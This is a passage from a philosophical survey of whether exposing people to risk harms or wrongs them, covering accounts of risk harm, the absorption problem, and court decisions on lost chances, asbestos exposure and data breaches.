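Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, argue that Shooter wrongs Target by exercising a dominating power over her. In political philosophy, one person usually counts as dominating another if she can interfere in the other's life as she pleases, without having to answer for it. For a few seconds, whether Target lived depended on Shooter's whim and the position of a cylinder, and Target had no say. Target can be dominated in this way without being worse off, just as a slave is under his master's power even if the master never gives an order.

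The authors begin with a protest in Chandler, Arizona, in December 2018, when residents threw rocks at the self-driving cars Google was testing in their neighbourhood and slashed the cars' tyres. Some feared that the cars made the streets unsafe, and one car had nearly hit a man's ten-year-old son. On an account based on probability, the residents should compare the risk from these cars with the risk from human drivers. An account based on domination can accommodate a different complaint, that a company was deciding what risks their children would run.

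The domination account covers babies and people in a coma, since they too can be at others' mercy. But like Lazar's appeal to good will, it has trouble explaining what changed that night, since Shooter had the power to kill Target all along. So the wrong of Roulette has to lie in using that power, and we need to explain why using it this way is so much worse than, say, using it to hide Target's slippers. The natural answer is that Shooter might have killed her, so the domination account seems to need the unificationist explanation as well.

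### Why people may drive to work

A theory that implies Roulette is wrong is not much use if it also implies that ordinary driving is wrong. Suppose a commuter's drive exposes each of 100 people along the route to a 1 in 1 billion risk of death. Her chance of killing someone is then about 1 in 10 million. Almost everyone thinks it is permissible for her to drive if she is sober and careful.

A threshold gives this result easily, because one in a billion is far below any plausible line. But it is unclear what the line applies to. If the commuter makes 500 trips a year for twenty years, each person along the route faces a total risk of:

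10,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 1/100,000

The total risk from twenty years of commuting is above the 1 in 500,000 threshold from the revolver case, so the commuting as a whole violates rights even though no single trip does. Raising the threshold enough to allow the commuting makes the problem of low-risk roulette worse. Oberdiek has a similar problem if he says that small risks leave an option acceptable, because many careful drivers together can make a road too dangerous to cross.

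Weighing benefits avoids the question of where to draw a line. At the US transport department's $14.2 million per death, the expected loss from one trip is $1.42, which is far less than most commuters would pay to avoid walking ten miles. McCarthy can use such reasoning even though he thinks the commuter infringes 100 rights, and so can someone who thinks that each lost fraction of expected welfare is a small harm. The trouble is that the game with 100,000 revolvers comes out well too:

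1/600,000 × $14,200,000 ≈ $24

If Shooter would pay $50 to play, the benefit exceeds the cost. Refusing to count the pleasure of endangering someone doesn't solve every case, because Smith's man plays to get toast and takes no pleasure in the danger. Contractualists face much the same problem when they discount a person's complaint against an action by the probability that it will injure her, because with enough revolvers that probability is so low that Target has almost no complaint.

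Anyone who relies on weighing also has to give up part of the constraint against harming. If each trip harms 100 people a little, either the constraint ignores very small harms or the commuter may harm people whenever the benefits are large enough. Finkelstein's defenders can avoid this problem if they count as harms only the risks that people would not accept for the sake of having roads. Placani can avoid it because careful drivers aren't aiming at anyone.

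Another approach treats driving as a shared practice. Each driver puts others at risk and accepts similar risks from them, and everybody gains from roads that carry ambulances and food. Hansson has defended a view of this kind, on which exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. This view, fair reciprocity, can explain why Shooter's game is unacceptable, since Target gains nothing from it and would still gain nothing if they agreed to take turns without telling each other when. A drunk driver can't appeal to the system, even on a trip that is safer than a long sober one, because he takes more than his share of the risk it allows.

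Reciprocity has difficulty justifying driving to people who lose more from it than they gain. A child who walks to school imposes almost no risk on drivers but bears a good deal from them, and someone who lives beside a motorway may lose more from it than she gains. Reciprocity therefore seems to justify driving only under certain conditions, such as speed limits near schools, and perhaps that is the right result. A domination theorist would add that licences, traffic laws and courts stop drivers from endangering people as they please, so pedestrians are not at their mercy as Target was at Shooter's.

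Normalcy, unlike reciprocity, explains why a single careful trip would be permissible even in a place with no shared practice of driving. If the careful commuter hits someone, there has to be a special explanation, such as a burst tyre or a child running out from behind a van. This remains true over twenty years of commuting, because no number of careful trips makes a death a normal result of one of them. If a drunk driver hits someone, "he was drunk" is all the explanation most people would want. But very dense traffic is a hard case for Smith, since in a city with enough cars a death every week may need no special explanation for the city as a whole, although it does for any one driver.

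Even if one of these views shows that the commuter may drive, some pedestrians will still die when careful drivers' brakes fail. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, asks what we owe to people who, through no fault of their own, suffer severe but foreseeable harm from activities that are risky but very useful to society. A right to drive does not settle what we owe them. If the pedestrians who escape injury also have a complaint, it matters whether being in danger added anything to the losses of those who were hit.

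## Adding the harm of a risk to the harm of its outcome

If being in danger is itself a harm, a pedestrian who gets hit has suffered two harms, the danger and the injury. Most discussions of risk harm use cases in which the injury never happens. Lazar complains that writers on the subject say little about what happens to our reasons against imposing a risk once someone gets hurt. Bowen raises a similar question about harm and thinks it is a problem for every account of risk harm.

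### Two people, one injury

In Bowen's case, Threatener exposes one person to a 0.5 chance of an electric shock and another to a 0.25 chance of the same shock. If neither gets the shock, someone who believes in risk harm will say that the first person suffered more harm, because she was in more danger. Bowen finds this plausible if risk is harmful at all.

The trouble starts if both of them get the shock. Suppose that it does 100 units of harm to each. Suppose also, as a rough measure, that the harm of being at risk is the harm of the shock multiplied by its probability. If the harms add up, the totals are:

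- Hana: 0.5 × 100 + 100 = 150
- Quentin: 0.25 × 100 + 100 = 125

But they had the same shock and the same burns, and they seem to have suffered equally. Bowen calls this the Magnitude of Harm Problem. The problem doesn't depend on the exact figures, since Hana's total harm will be greater on any measure that counts a greater danger as a greater harm.

Bowen thinks the result looks even worse when nobody imposes the risk. If lightning strikes two hikers and injures them equally, it is hard to believe that one of them suffered more harm because she had been standing where lightning was more likely to strike. He adds that if compensation is proportional to harm, Threatener owes Hana more than Quentin. A large enough risk can also make up for a smaller injury. Someone who faces a 0.9 risk of an injury worth 66, and then suffers it, ends up with:

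0.9 × 66 + 66 ≈ 125

That is as much harm as Quentin suffered, although Quentin's injury was half as bad again.

One reply is that when we call Hana and Quentin equally harmed, we are thinking only of the shock. But Bowen thinks that even all things considered, Threatener did not harm Hana more.

A better reply is that the rough measure exaggerates risk harm. If being at risk did only a hundredth as much harm, the totals would be 100.5 and 100.25, and nobody's intuitions about two burned people are precise enough to distinguish them. But one of the main attractions of risk harm was that it was supposed to explain why Target has such a stringent right against Shooter, and so slight a harm can't explain that.

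Bowen's problem is about how much harm people suffer, so he can still say that Threatener *wronged* Hana more. Lazar defends a similar claim about people who die. Suppose his demolition worker, Allie, kills Bruce, who is trapped in the building. Many people would say that she is more to blame if she thought there was an 80 per cent chance that someone was inside than if she thought there was a 1 per cent chance, but that in light of all the facts her act was equally bad either way. Lazar thinks the killing itself is objectively worse in the 80 per cent version, because the probability on which she acted is one of the facts.

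Bowen could accept all of this. But Lazar also writes of the "additional harm" of exposing Bruce to risk, which he explains by Bruce's interest in security. On this view, Bruce suffers more harm in the 80 per cent version, although he dies in the same explosion. The claim that Allie wronged him more is much more plausible than the claim that he suffered more harm.

### Absorption

According to Bowen, Finkelstein answers that the outcome harm absorbs the risk harm. If the shock comes, Hana and Quentin have each suffered a total harm of 100. If it doesn't, Hana has suffered 50 and Quentin 25.

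Placani also accepts absorption, and uses it against two objections that Finkelstein discussed. One is double counting. If the harms add up, a broken leg is worse for you when it results from a risk of a broken leg than when it doesn't, but Placani says that "a broken limb is a broken limb after all". The other is an infinite regress, because an injury may come at the end of a series of increasing risks.

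Coin tosses illustrate the regress. Suppose Threatener tosses a coin twice and shocks Quentin only if it lands heads both times. Quentin's risk is 0.25 before the first toss and 0.5 after the first head. If the shock's harm is 100 and the risk at each stage also counts as a harm, Quentin suffers 25 + 50 + 100 = 175 when he is shocked. If Threatener instead uses a single draw with a 0.25 chance of a shock, he suffers only 125. Dividing the same process into more stages could make the total as large as you like.

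Absorption avoids both problems, but Bowen can't see the principle behind it. It is odd that a harm should last only if a different harm doesn't occur. He also objects to the arithmetic. If Hana would still have suffered a harm of 50 had she escaped the shock, then the shock makes her only 50 worse off. By the same reasoning, it makes Quentin 75 worse off. So the same shock seems to harm Quentin one and a half times as much as it harms Hana, just because he was in less danger beforehand.

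One could say that since the shock came, its probability must have been 1 all along, so Hana and Quentin were at equal risk. Bowen replies that, by the same reasoning, if no shock comes, its probability was 0 all along, so people who escape the shock suffer no risk harm.

Placani explains absorption by comparing the harm of being at risk to a seed and the injury to the plant that may grow from it, which includes the seed. This fits badly with her reply to Hurd's charge of circularity, where she needs the harm to dignity and the wound to be different kinds of harm. If they are, it is hard to see how one could include the other. Suppose that in Placani's example no car had blocked the daughter's shot, and the daughter had wounded her mother. If the wound absorbs the harm to dignity, the mother has suffered no more than if a hunter's stray bullet had caused the same wound, and her daughter's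 contempt would count as a harm only if the shot failed to hit her.

### Harms that pre-empt other harms

Bowen considers defending absorption by comparing it with pre-emption. Suppose Ann shoots Beth, but Anna would have shot her if Ann hadn't. Beth is no worse off than she would have been without Ann's shot, yet Ann has clearly harmed her. Similarly, perhaps the shock can do Hana 100 units of harm even though it leaves her only 50 worse off than a lucky escape would have. She would have suffered the other 50 anyway, just as Beth would have been shot anyway.

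This would make the shock equally harmful to both victims. But it relies on a kind of case that is already difficult for the counterfactual account of harm, and Bowen thinks it isn't obvious what defenders of that account should say about such cases. He also asks why the badness of an injury should pre-empt the badness of having been at risk.

The comparison also fails for a simpler reason. Ann's shot pre-empts Anna's because Anna never fires, whereas Hana was already in danger before the shock came. If Anna had already shot Beth in the arm when Ann fired, Beth would have two wounds, and the later shot would not have cancelled the earlier one.

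### A running total

Absorption makes more sense as a claim about expected welfare. This is a reconstruction, since Finkelstein argues from preferences instead. Suppose we keep a running total of how far each person's expected welfare has fallen below its starting point:

| | Before the risk | During the risk | If the shock comes | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 0 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
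| Quentin | 0 | 25 | 100 | 0 |

If both get the shock, their totals are equal because the 50 and the 100 are successive measurements of one loss, and we don't add those together. If your savings are down $50 on Monday and down $100 on Friday, you have lost $100, not $150. This also removes the regress. When Threatener tosses the coin twice, Quentin's total goes from 25 to 50 to 100, and it would still end at 100 if there were a thousand stages.

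The running total also explains Bowen's figures of 50 and 75 for the harm of the shock. The shock raises Hana's total from 50 to 100 and Quentin's from 25 to 100, because her prospects already included more of the loss than his did. But on the counterfactual account, the shock does each of them 100 units of harm, because both totals would have gone back to zero without it. Bowen gets 50 and 75 only because he assumes, for the sake of argument, that people who escape the shock keep their risk harm.

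Finkelstein, however, needs that assumption, because she holds that risk harm remains after the danger has passed. So the running total gives absorption a principled basis, but it makes risk harm a temporary loss that people recover in full if they escape the outcome. If Hana escapes, she is 50 worse off while the danger lasts and has lost nothing once it ends.

A defender might answer that a temporary loss is still a loss, so the time Hana spent 50 down counts against her life. But then that time also counts if she gets the shock. She was 50 down before the shock, while Quentin was only 25 down, so their totals are unequal again. If the danger is brief, as in Roulette, where it lasts a few seconds, the difference may be tiny, but then the harm to someone who escapes is tiny too.

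We could also measure harm by the worst point that the running total reaches. This gives the figures Finkelstein wants, 50 and 25 for the lucky and 100 for anyone who gets the shock. But a person who escapes a 0.99 risk of the shock would then have suffered 99, almost as much as someone who got it, and anyone would much rather be the person who escaped. Repeated risks are also a problem for this measure. Suppose Threatener puts Hana through the same 0.5 risk ten times and she escapes every time. If we take the worst point of the whole series, the last nine rounds did her no harm. If we take the worst point of each round and add them up, she has suffered 500, five times the harm of the shock.

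It seems that a loss of expected welfare can't produce all the results Finkelstein wants. If only the final total counts, people with the same injury are harmed equally, but people who escape injury have lost nothing. If some of the loss remains after the danger passes, either people with the same injury are harmed unequally or near misses count as far too harmful.

### The same case on other accounts

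Preference accounts do no better with Hana and Quentin. Suppose frustrating Hana's preference against a 0.5 risk does her 50 units of harm, and frustrating Quentin's preference does 25. The shock frustrates a different preference, and they were still in danger beforehand, so its 100 units of harm are added to the harm of the risk. The totals are 150 for Hana and 125 for Quentin.

Bowen considers whether people's preferences about risk could justify absorption. If people want to avoid the risk only because they want to avoid the shock, the preference about risk might no longer matter once the shock comes. But then the preference is derivative, and on his view frustrating it doesn't harm anyone, including those who escape the shock. If Hana instead wants safety for its own sake, there is no reason to stop counting that preference when she gets the shock. Her risk harm is therefore either zero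 or 50, and it is the same whether or not she gets the shock, so neither possibility gives Finkelstein the absorption she wants. Zhou defends the claim that unwanted risks are harmful against general objections about its undesirable implications. Unless he rejects Bowen's intuition that Hana and Quentin suffered equally, he needs an answer to this objection too.

Oberdiek's account may avoid the problem, because on his view a risk affects autonomy through the possibility of injury rather than its probability. If both risks are serious enough to make the same options unacceptable, Hana and Quentin lose the same amount, say 10 units, and each has a total of 110. But the totals are equal only because the account ignores the difference between a 0.5 and a 0.25 risk, which is what Maheshwari objected to in the case of the traps. The problem also returns if we add a third person, who gets the same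 shock from a toaster that had a one-in-a-billion chance of shocking her. A risk that small closes off no options, so her total is 100, and Hana has still suffered more from the same shock.

Absorption is a little easier to justify when the harm is a loss of autonomy, because nobody can lose the same option twice. If the shock leaves Hana unable to walk for a week, she can't use the garden path that week whether or not it is dangerous. But this reasoning doesn't apply to the options she lost before the shock.

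Placani limits her argument for the dignity account to people who aim at harm, so suppose that Threatener wants both Hana and Quentin to get the shock. Bowen suggests that she could treat the harm to dignity as a single harm that the shock doesn't repeat. But he objects that a greater risk presumably shows greater disrespect, whether or not the shock comes. If the disrespect does Hana 10 units of harm and Quentin 5, their totals with the shock are 110 and 105, and the Magnitude of Harm Problem arises again.

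But it seems less of a problem here than elsewhere. Many people would agree that Threatener treated Hana worse, and someone who counts disrespect as a harm should expect that to affect her total. The dignity account also gives the right answer about the hikers, because a lightning strike involves no disrespect. They suffer 100 each, however likely the strike was. Placani might do better to give up absorption and say that a broken limb is worse when someone breaks it on purpose.

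But the extra 10 units of harm would then come from disrespect, not danger. Hana would have as good a claim to them if Threatener's machine had been unplugged without her knowing, as with the secretly unloaded revolver.

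## How courts treat claims for risk alone

Judges who award damages have to say what a person lost and how much it was worth, so they have had to decide whether risk alone warrants compensation. In negligence law, it usually doesn't. A claimant has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it, and caused her actual harm. *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry 2022) traces this requirement back to the earliest English negligence cases, and quotes an American appeals court's remark that speeding is wrongful "but not tortious, if no one is injured". Under this rule Adam, the pedestrian whom Beth narrowly missed while drunk, has no claim against her. In 2008 Oregon's Supreme Court applied the rule to dismiss the case of a smoker who said that cigarettes had raised her risk of lung cancer.

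Some claimants have still won money when they could prove only that their chances had worsened. The money may compensate them for something other than the risk, such as fear, the cost of medical tests, or part of an injury that the defendant may have caused, so these awards don't necessarily show that the law counts risk as a harm.

### Lost chances of recovery

Stephen Hotson was 13 when he fell twelve feet from a tree and injured his hip. The hospital missed the fracture for five days, and he developed a permanent disability of the joint. In *Hotson v East Berkshire Health Authority*, the trial judge found a 75 per cent chance that the fall had already made this inevitable, and a 25 per cent chance that prompt treatment would have saved the joint. According to the legal database Casemine, he awarded £150 for the pain during the delay and a quarter of the £46,000 at which he valued the disability:

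0.25 × £46,000 = £11,500

The law lords, then Britain's highest judges, unanimously reversed the award for the lost chance in 1987. In their view the fall had settled the outcome, because either enough blood vessels had survived it or they hadn't. On the balance of probabilities they hadn't, so the hospital had no chance left to destroy. The ex post theorist reasons similarly about Roulette, where the cylinder had stopped before Shooter pulled the trigger. But Hotson, unlike Target, did suffer the injury. The £11,500 award was compensation for his disabled hip, reduced because of doubt about whether the hospital had caused the disability.

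The House of Lords returned to the question in *Gregg v. Scott* (2005). Malcolm Gregg showed his doctor a lump under his arm, and Dr Scott told him it was harmless fatty tissue. It was non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, and the mistake delayed treatment by about nine months, during which the cancer spread. Experts put his chance of surviving ten years free of the disease at 42 per cent with prompt treatment and 25 per cent with the delay. The trial judge dismissed the claim because Gregg would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment. The Lords upheld the dismissal by three votes to two.

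Lord Nicholls, dissenting, thought it made no sense that a patient can win damages if a doctor's negligence reduces his chance of recovery from 60 to 40 per cent, but not if it reduces his chance from 40 per cent to nothing. He thought that a patient with poor prospects loses something real when negligence makes them worse, and that the size of the chance should affect only the amount of compensation.

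Lord Hoffmann answered that the law treats everything as having a determinate cause, even when nobody knows what it is. The course of Gregg's disease was not random, and uncertainty about it was a lack of knowledge, which the law handles through the burden of proof. Perry argues similarly that risk can't be a harm. Yet English judges have long compensated people for some lost chances. In 1911 a woman won damages because the organisers of a beauty competition had wrongly deprived her of a chance to be among the winners, and a client can sue a solicitor who misses the deadline for her lawsuit, even if she might have lost it. Hoffmann suggested that the law treats human choices as free, unlike the growth of a tumour, and that a chance of money can resemble a piece of property, like a lottery ticket. He admitted that some of the distinctions rest on policy.

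The comparison with a lottery ticket explains these cases better than the appeal to free will does, because a ticket can be sold before the draw and nobody could have bought Gregg's 42 per cent chance. Baroness Hale, who voted with Hoffmann, similarly said that expected money and a chance of money are both money, whereas a leg and a chance of keeping a leg are quite different things.

Gregg's case is closer to a pure risk than Hotson's because Gregg was still alive. When the law lords heard his appeal, he had survived about eight years since his treatment began, the last three without a relapse. Lord Phillips thought his prospects might by then be better than they would have looked, statistically, if treatment had begun on time. If the trial court had paid him for the fall in his chances from 42 to 25 per cent, it would have compensated him for a loss that later seemed to have vanished. Similarly,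 the running total of Hana's expected welfare returns to zero when she escapes the shock. Phillips left open whether patients should recover a proportion of their damages once the bad outcome has happened.

Judges award damages for future risks when the claimant already has an injury. Nicholls gave the example of a head injury that brings a 20 per cent increased risk of epilepsy, which a court will take into account in the award. Suppose damages for epilepsy would be £100,000 and five people have such injuries. Each gets £20,000 for the risk, and on average four of them never develop epilepsy and keep the money. Their awards are better explained as forecasts, which the judge has to make because a claimant normally gets one trial and one award, than as compensation for the risk itself. In some cases English courts can now award provisional damages, which let a claimant come back for more if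 the disease appears, and the claimant would have no reason to wait if the risk were itself the harm.

### The five steps in Massachusetts

Three years after Gregg lost, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court reached the opposite result in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum*. Kimiyoshi Matsuyama was 42 when he first saw Dr Neil Birnbaum in 1995, complaining of heartburn and difficulty breathing associated with eating. Birnbaum knew that Matsuyama had a higher than usual risk of stomach cancer, but for almost four years he ordered no test that would have found it. A scan in May 1999 showed a two-centimetre mass in the stomach, and Matsuyama died that October. The jury found that he had a 37.5 per cent chance of survival when Birnbaum was first negligent, so under the old rule his family would have received nothing for his death.

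The court held that when a doctor's negligence reduces a patient's chance of survival, the patient has already suffered a real injury, even if the chance was below one half. It described this as a theory of injury, not of causation. The family still had to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that Birnbaum had reduced the chance. The court then told juries how to value the loss, using the example of a patient whose chance falls from 45 to 15 per cent:

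1. Work out the full damages for the death: $600,000.
2. Find the chance of survival just before the negligence: 45 per cent.
3. Find the chance of survival after it: 15 per cent.
4. Subtract the second chance from the first: 45 − 15 = 30 per cent.
5. Multiply the full damages by the difference: 0.30 × $600,000 = $180,000.

Matsuyama's jury had valued his death at $875,000 and multiplied this by 37.5 per cent to get $328,125, on top of $160,000 for his pain and suffering. The $328,125 was correct only if the negligence left him no chance of survival. Witnesses had put his remaining chance at between 0 and 5 per cent, and at 5 per cent the five steps would give $284,375. The court let the larger figure stand because the defendants had not properly raised this objection at trial.

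The wording of the decision gives the believer in risk harm almost everything she wants, since the court treats a chance of survival as something valuable that a person can lose. It is less clear that the money pays for the chance. Imagine 100 patients like the one in the court's example. Fifty-five would die whatever the doctor did, 30 die because of his negligence, and 15 survive in spite of it. If each of the 85 bereaved families receives $180,000, the doctor pays:

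85 × $180,000 = $15.3 million

But he caused 30 deaths, which at $600,000 each come to $18 million. Critics of the formula say that once a court knows the patient has died, it should leave survivors out of the calculation. The chance that negligence caused any particular death is then 30 in 85, so each family should receive about $211,765, for a total of $18 million.

The missing $2.7 million equals $180,000 for each of the 15 survivors. The five steps measure the loss as if the lost chance were the injury and every patient had suffered it, so the total falls short if only bereaved families claim. Paying the survivors would make up the shortfall, but it would also give $180,000 to someone who is alive and well because the doctor's mistake turned out not to matter, and few people would think she had lost that much.

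The court limited the decision to medical malpractice. One of its reasons was that medical statistics are unusually good. Another was that patients expect a doctor to take every reasonable step to get them the best outcome, while a driver has made no such commitment to the people he passes. The second is a good reason to hold doctors liable for the chances they waste, but it depends on what doctors owe their patients, so it doesn't imply that anyone whose chances fall is worse off.

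On the same day, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (2008) decided *Renzi v. Paredes*, in which delay had cut a woman's chance of surviving breast cancer from above 50% to below 50%. The court held that her family could recover for the lost chance even though the jury had found the doctors not liable for her death. The magazine Medical Economics quotes the court's rule that a jury may hold a doctor liable for the death or for the lost chance, "but not for both".

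This closely resembles Finkelstein's claim that outcome harm absorbs risk harm, but the court can justify it more easily than she can. If damages for a lost chance compensate for a death when nobody can prove who caused it, then a family that can prove who caused it has no further loss to claim. But then a patient who survives has no claim either.

### What kind of injury a lost chance is

Kenneth Simons, the tort scholar who reviewed Oberdiek's book, asks in the title of a 2024 article whether a lost chance of a better medical outcome is a new tort, a new type of compensable injury, or a new causation rule. The choice matters when the patient survives. If the lost chance is an injury, she has been injured. If courts have only relaxed the rules for proving who caused a bad outcome, she has no claim, because there was no bad outcome. A new tort might or might not cover her, depending on whether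 the people who design it think the wrong is complete without a loss.

Pressman (2026), in *Probabilistic Tort Law*, rejects the idea that the lost chance is the injury. He thinks courts should relax the burden of proof in every kind of tort case and pay claimants in proportion to the probability that the defendant caused their harm. He cites a 2015 survey that found that 24 American states had adopted some version of the lost-chance doctrine and 17 had rejected it. He argues that judges reject it partly because nobody has given a plausible reason for limiting it to doctors.

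His examples show how uneven the present results are. The fourth column below gives the probability that the negligence caused the harm, which is the added risk divided by the total risk.

| Case | Risk without the defendant's act | Risk with it | Chance that the act caused the harm | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Herskovits* (late diagnosis) | 61% | 75% | 19% | Partial |
| *Renzi* (late diagnosis) | 42% | 70% | 40% | Partial |
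| *McBride* (medical malpractice) | 15% | 30–35% | 50–57% | Full |
| *Marder* (contraceptive device) | 3% | 3.9–5.7% | 23–47% | None |
| *Manko* (swine flu vaccine) | Not given | 3.4 times as high | 71% | Full |

The table also shows why the family in *Renzi* couldn't prove that the doctors caused the death. Of every 100 patients, 42 would have died even with prompt treatment and 70 died with the delay, so the delay caused only 28 of the 70 deaths. A claimant can generally show that a defendant probably caused the harm only if the defendant more than doubled the risk.

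Under Pressman's proposal, everyone in the table would receive partial damages. The woman who used the contraceptive device would get something, and the man who took the vaccine would get less than he actually received. Hale had objected to such reductions in *Gregg*. If a doctor's mistake probably cost you a leg worth £100,000, you now receive the whole sum, but under proportional damages you would receive only £90,000 for losing a 90 per cent chance of keeping it. Hale thought this would make ordinary cases harder to settle and leave many injured people worse off. Pressman accepts the lower awards as the fair counterpart of the higher ones, and leaves open whether total payments would rise or fall.

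Every claimant in the table suffered the harm. Pressman says the doctrine gives no reason to redefine tort law as being about harms risked, so Perry or Rowe could accept his whole proposal without conceding that anyone is worse off for having been in danger. The lost-chance decisions are much better evidence that courts will apportion the cost of an injury according to probability than that they regard a reduced chance as an injury in itself.

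### Exposure without illness

People who have breathed in asbestos or drunk polluted water sue over illnesses they may never develop. In *Gregg*, Hale worried that if the law generally treated a lost chance as an injury, anyone a defendant had exposed to asbestos or cigarette smoke could sue before falling ill. A court would then have to guess how much to award or wait to see whether the person fell ill, unless it awarded only a modest sum for anxiety.

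Two years later, in *Johnston v NEI International Combustion* (2007), the law lords considered such claims from workers whose employers had negligently exposed them to asbestos. The workers had developed pleural plaques, which are patches of scarring on the membrane around the lungs. Plaques hardly ever cause symptoms and don't turn into cancer, but they show that the body contains asbestos fibres, which can cause fatal disease. The claimants argued that the plaques, the risk of disease and their anxiety about it should together count as damage, even if none would alone. The law lords held that the three were not actionable damage, either separately or together. One claimant who had become clinically depressed also lost, because his employer couldn't have foreseen that reaction to news of his plaques.

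This result is hard to reconcile with the treatment of the 20 per cent risk of epilepsy. A worker with a compensable lung disease can include the risk of cancer and his fear of it in his claim, but a worker with only pleural plaques can include neither, even if the risk is the same. If the risk were itself a harm, a claimant shouldn't need another injury to recover for it. If it is not a harm, it is puzzling that having another injury allows him to recover for it, unless the award is a forecast of what may happen to someone who already has a claim. In 2009 the Scottish Parliament reversed the result for Scotland with a statute that treats pleural plaques as an actionable injury.

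American judges have drawn a similar line about fear. Michael Buckley was a railway pipe fitter whose employer negligently exposed him to asbestos for three years. He had no symptoms, and sued for his fear of cancer and the cost of regular medical checks. As Adar and Perry recount, the US Supreme Court rejected both claims in 1997. In 2003, in a case they also cite, the same court allowed railway workers to recover for fear of cancer when they already had asbestosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, though Buckley's fear may have been as strong as theirs. Some American courts let people recover for emotional distress only if they suffered a physical impact, while others also allow claims from anyone who was in physical danger. Even the more generous courts are compensating distress, so someone who slept through the danger would recover nothing.

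State courts disagree about whether healthy people can recover the cost of medical monitoring. In 1987 New Jersey's Supreme Court considered the claims of 339 residents of Jackson Township, where a public landfill had contaminated the well water. It upheld an award of about $8.2 million for yearly medical surveillance, but refused to compensate the residents for their increased risk of disease, which nobody had been able to quantify. In 2009 the Massachusetts court that had decided *Matsuyama* allowed smokers with no diagnosed illness to seek the cost of chest scans if smoke had damaged their tissue enough to raise their risk of cancer substantially.

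Michigan's Supreme Court refused in 2005 to order a medical monitoring programme for people who lived on a flood plain that Dow Chemical had polluted with dioxin, because none of them claimed a present physical injury. New York's highest court refused a similar claim by smokers in 2013. Judges who reject these claims fear that healthy claimants will use up money that sick people will need later, and often add that legislatures should decide. Even if both reasons are sound, a person who has to pay for scans may still have lost something.

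The New Jersey decision most clearly separates the costs that a risk creates from the risk itself. The court awarded the residents $8.2 million for medical tests, a cost they would have to bear, like the $300 scans for the visitors whom the hospital exposed to radiation. It awarded them nothing for the risk. An ex post theorist already counts the cost of tests as harm. Someone who thinks that risk is itself a harm can count it too, but she has to explain why the court paid only for the tests. A large part of the explanation in this case is that the residents had no figure for their risk.

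### Records in a file and records on the internet

Claims for pure risk rarely reach a court, because the person at risk doesn't know she has anything to sue about. A class action can avoid this problem, since lawyers can sue on behalf of thousands of people who don't know they were put at risk. The US Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* is probably the closest any major court has come to ruling on pure risk.

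TransUnion, a credit reporting company, sold an extra service that compared people's names with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The service checked only first and last names, so it flagged many innocent people. A car dealer saw the alert on Sergio Ramirez's report and refused to sell him a car. Ramirez sued on behalf of a class of 8,185 people, including himself. TransUnion had sent misleading reports about 1,853 class members to businesses. The other 6,332 had similar alerts in their files, but TransUnion had not sent them to any business during the period the lawsuit covered.

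The court held, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 could seek damages for the false alerts in a federal court. The majority compared the others to a woman who drives home ahead of a reckless driver, arrives safely and so has no reason to sue. They also found it hard to see how a risk could harm people who didn't know about it. But they said that a person who faces a sufficiently imminent and serious risk may ask a federal court for an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, to prevent the harm. She can't claim damages for the risk once it has passed.

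This fits the ex post view well, because there is a strong reason to stop a danger before the outcome is known, and afterwards there may be nothing to repair. But people who think risk is itself a harm can accept injunctions too. The majority were also interpreting the part of the US Constitution that limits what federal courts may hear. They asked whether the claimants' injury resembled those for which American courts have traditionally allowed people to sue, which is a question about legal history. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the four dissenters, argued from the same history that people could once sue over a violation of their private rights without proving any further loss. Neither reading of the history would show whether the 6,332 were worse off.

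The majority did not rule out a claim by someone who knew of a risk and suffered emotionally because of it. The Court of Justice of the European Union recognized that kind of loss in December 2023. Hackers had broken into the systems of Bulgaria's tax agency in 2019, and the personal data of more than six million people had appeared online. One of them sued for about €510 because she feared someone would misuse her data. The court held that such fear can by itself be non-material damage under the EU's data protection law, but national judges must check that it is well founded.

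A case the next month confirmed that the court was compensating fear. A German electronics shop had given a customer's purchase and credit documents to the wrong person, and staff got them back within about half an hour, apparently before anyone had read them. The court said that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse doesn't entitle anyone to compensation. So in Europe customers can claim for well-founded fear, but not for a breach they never hear about. The size of the risk matters because it affects whether the fear is reasonable.

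### Why judges might be a poor guide to harm

These courts have awarded damages for discounted outcomes, reasonable fears and medical tests far more readily than for risk alone. That is some evidence for the ex post view, since many careful people have looked for a loss in these cases and usually found it in something other than the risk itself. But it is weak evidence, because judges can refuse a claim for reasons unrelated to whether the claimant lost anything. In *Gregg*, the majority worried about costs to insurers and the health service and about more complicated trials, and Hale said that she reached her conclusion with regret.

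Decisions in favour of claimants have the same weakness. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court relied partly on deterrence, because the old rule excused negligent doctors whenever their patients were already likely to die. Deterrence would be a reason to make Birnbaum pay even if a lost chance harmed nobody.

Conduct can be legally wrong even when the victim has no claim for damages. Target couldn't sue Shooter for negligence because she suffered no damage, or for assault because that tort requires the victim to expect an attack and she was asleep. Yet many American states would treat Shooter's game as the crime of reckless endangerment. Trespass is a tort even when it causes no damage, and Hale said more generally that some wrongs are actionable without damage.

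Adar and Perry propose to drop the harm requirement from negligence and let people sue over any unreasonable and foreseeable risk. They think the search for a harm in cases like Buckley's has led judges and scholars to blur the difference between risks and harms, either by finding another loss that the risk caused, such as distress, or by calling the risk itself a loss. Israel's Supreme Court once treated the infringement of a patient's autonomy as a separate kind of harm, which is close to Oberdiek's view, but it later treated the infringement as a kind of emotional harm.

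Those who favor allowing claims for risk alone give three arguments. First, people already have a legal duty not to expose others to unreasonable risks, so it is incoherent to treat a breach of that duty as a wrong only once somebody gets hurt. Second, exposing a person to such a risk wrongs her morally whatever happens next, and it is unfair to leave her without redress. Third, courts could prevent bad conduct more directly by acting before an injury than by making people pay afterwards. Under this approach, Buckley could have asked for an order to stop the exposure while he was still working in the asbestos, and perhaps for punitive damages if his employer had been reckless.

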